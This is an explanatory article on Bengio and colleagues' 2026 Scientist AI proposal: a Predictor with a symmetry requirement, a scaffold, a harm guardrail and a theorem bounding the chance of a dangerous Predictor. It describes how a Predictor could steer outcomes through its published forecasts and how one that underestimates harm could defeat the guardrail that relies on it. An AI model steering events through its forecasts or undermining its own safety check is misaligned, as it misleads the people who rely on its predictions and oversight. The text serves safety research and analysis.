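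Formally, this requirement is a symmetry. If two futures share the same past and are equally likely under the prior, swapping them must make no difference to the training. Bengio and colleagues illustrate what this rules out with an imaginary marker that moves one step left or right at a time. If the Predictor publishes a probability between 25% and 75% for a step to the right, that becomes the true probability, so its forecasts can steer the marker. A Predictor with the symmetry has to treat left and right as mirror images, so it can't steer the marker towards position 5 without also steering it towards −5. They acknowledge that it could still steer the marker towards 0.

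In this example, the symmetry doesn't rule out a preference for predictability either. A Predictor could forecast a 75% chance of a right step to the right of 0 and a 75% chance of a left step to the left of 0. These forecasts treat both sides alike and earn an expected quadratic score of 0.81 on almost every step, compared with 0.75 for forecasts of 50%. Preventing this preference therefore depends on the informal rule against training on the effects of deployed predictions. Bengio and colleagues leave the exact relationship between the two requirements to future work.

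The Predictor can still forecast the effects of its own answers. A user could ask for the chance of a bank run if the newspaper published 0.1. Ordinary code around the Predictor, called the scaffold, tests possible reports to find one that would remain accurate after publication. In the original bank-run example, it would find 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. The scoring rule gave no good basis for choosing among these, but the developers could program the scaffold to publish the one with the lowest chance of a run. Bengio and colleagues require all such choices to follow explicit criteria that people can audit.

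### The guardrail and the safety bound

The scaffold also includes a guardrail. Before releasing an answer, the guardrail queries the Predictor for the probability of a specified harm if the answer is released and if it is withheld. It withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by at least a set threshold. For example, if the probability of harm is 1% without the answer and 3% with it, releasing the answer roughly triples the odds and raises the log-odds by about 1.1, so a guardrail with a threshold of 0.5 would withhold it.

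The guardrail and the answers rely on the same Predictor, so a Predictor that consistently underestimated harm would defeat the guardrail. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if deploying it behind the guardrail would raise the posterior log-odds of harm above a set limit. Their theorem bounds the chance that training produces such a Predictor.

The theorem sorts all possible Predictors into narrow bands by their training loss. Let R be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the parameters are still random. Let C be the largest factor by which training can multiply that share within a band. Then, at every step of training,

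chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

If at most one Predictor in a billion were dangerous within each band, and training could make dangerous Predictors at most 1,000 times as common, the chance of training producing one would be at most one in a million. The proof is short because a bound that holds in every band also holds for the average across bands. Showing that C and R are small is harder.

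Bengio and colleagues expect C to be small because nothing in the training favours dangerous Predictors. They expect R to be small because the harms they consider require many coordinated errors. In their example, a mental-health chatbot's guardrail would have to miss the danger 100 times with each of 100 users. If each error had a 1% chance and the errors were independent, the chance of all 10,000 errors occurring would be 10 to the power of −20,000.

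They say the theorem does not assume independence, which matters because a neural network tends to answer similar questions in similar ways. A single flaw, such as treating gently worded advice as harmless, could therefore cause most of the errors at once. If one Predictor in 1,000 had such a flaw, R would be about one in 1,000 or more, however many errors the harm required. They accept in their appendix that the argument weakens if harmful errors lie along common directions of variation among Predictors with similar losses.

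Measuring R is also difficult. Developers could sample untrained networks, but almost none would predict as well as a trained one, so developers would learn little about the low-loss bands that matter most. Bengio and colleagues say that such experiments could refute the claim that R is small but could not establish it.

The safety case also assumes that the guardrail would be good enough if the Predictor were perfect. Checking each answer separately doesn't guarantee this. Twenty answers that each raise the log-odds of harm by 0.09 would all pass a threshold of 0.1, but together they could multiply the odds by six.

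### Limits, criticism and tests

The safety case covers only harm that arises from the Predictor's hidden tendencies. Bengio and colleagues exclude honest mistakes caused by too little data or computation, misuse of accurate answers, malicious prompts, and a prior or dataset that someone has rigged. They leave open whether the guarantee holds when several Predictors interact, a situation that caused problems for counterfactual oracles. They also don't show that an agent built around the Predictor would be safe. The Predictor might also have knowledge that it can't express in words, so they consider eliciting latent knowledge (getting a model to reveal what it internally represents) only partly solved.

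*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, an online critique, argues that the proposal does not address the consequences of success and would run into the same alignment failures as agents. It also argues that the method would fall short for practical and theoretical reasons, and doubts that an AI could predict the world without modelling itself. The 2026 design avoids this last problem because the Predictor treats its own published answers as events in the world. The objection about success is harder to dismiss, because an accurate Predictor would be very useful for choosing an agent's actions and companies would have commercial reasons to use it that way. Companies would also be tempted to train it on live results, since a model trained only on a fixed dataset becomes outdated as the world changes.

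There is little experimental evidence for either design. Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the counterfactual oracle only with their small network and simulated companies. The 2026 paper on Scientist AI reports no trained Predictor. It lists requirements for the software that rewrites the data but gives no complete algorithm, and it leaves empirical tests to future work. LawZero announced the paper in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which calls it a new mathematical framework. According to Robert Wiblin's summary of an interview with Bengio, the near-term aim is to use the Predictor as a guardrail.

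Forecasters such as AlphaBet meet one of the requirements, because their developers trained them on archived events that no forecast could change. But AlphaBet's tests measured its accuracy on archived events, so they don't show whether its answers would change if people were going to act on them.
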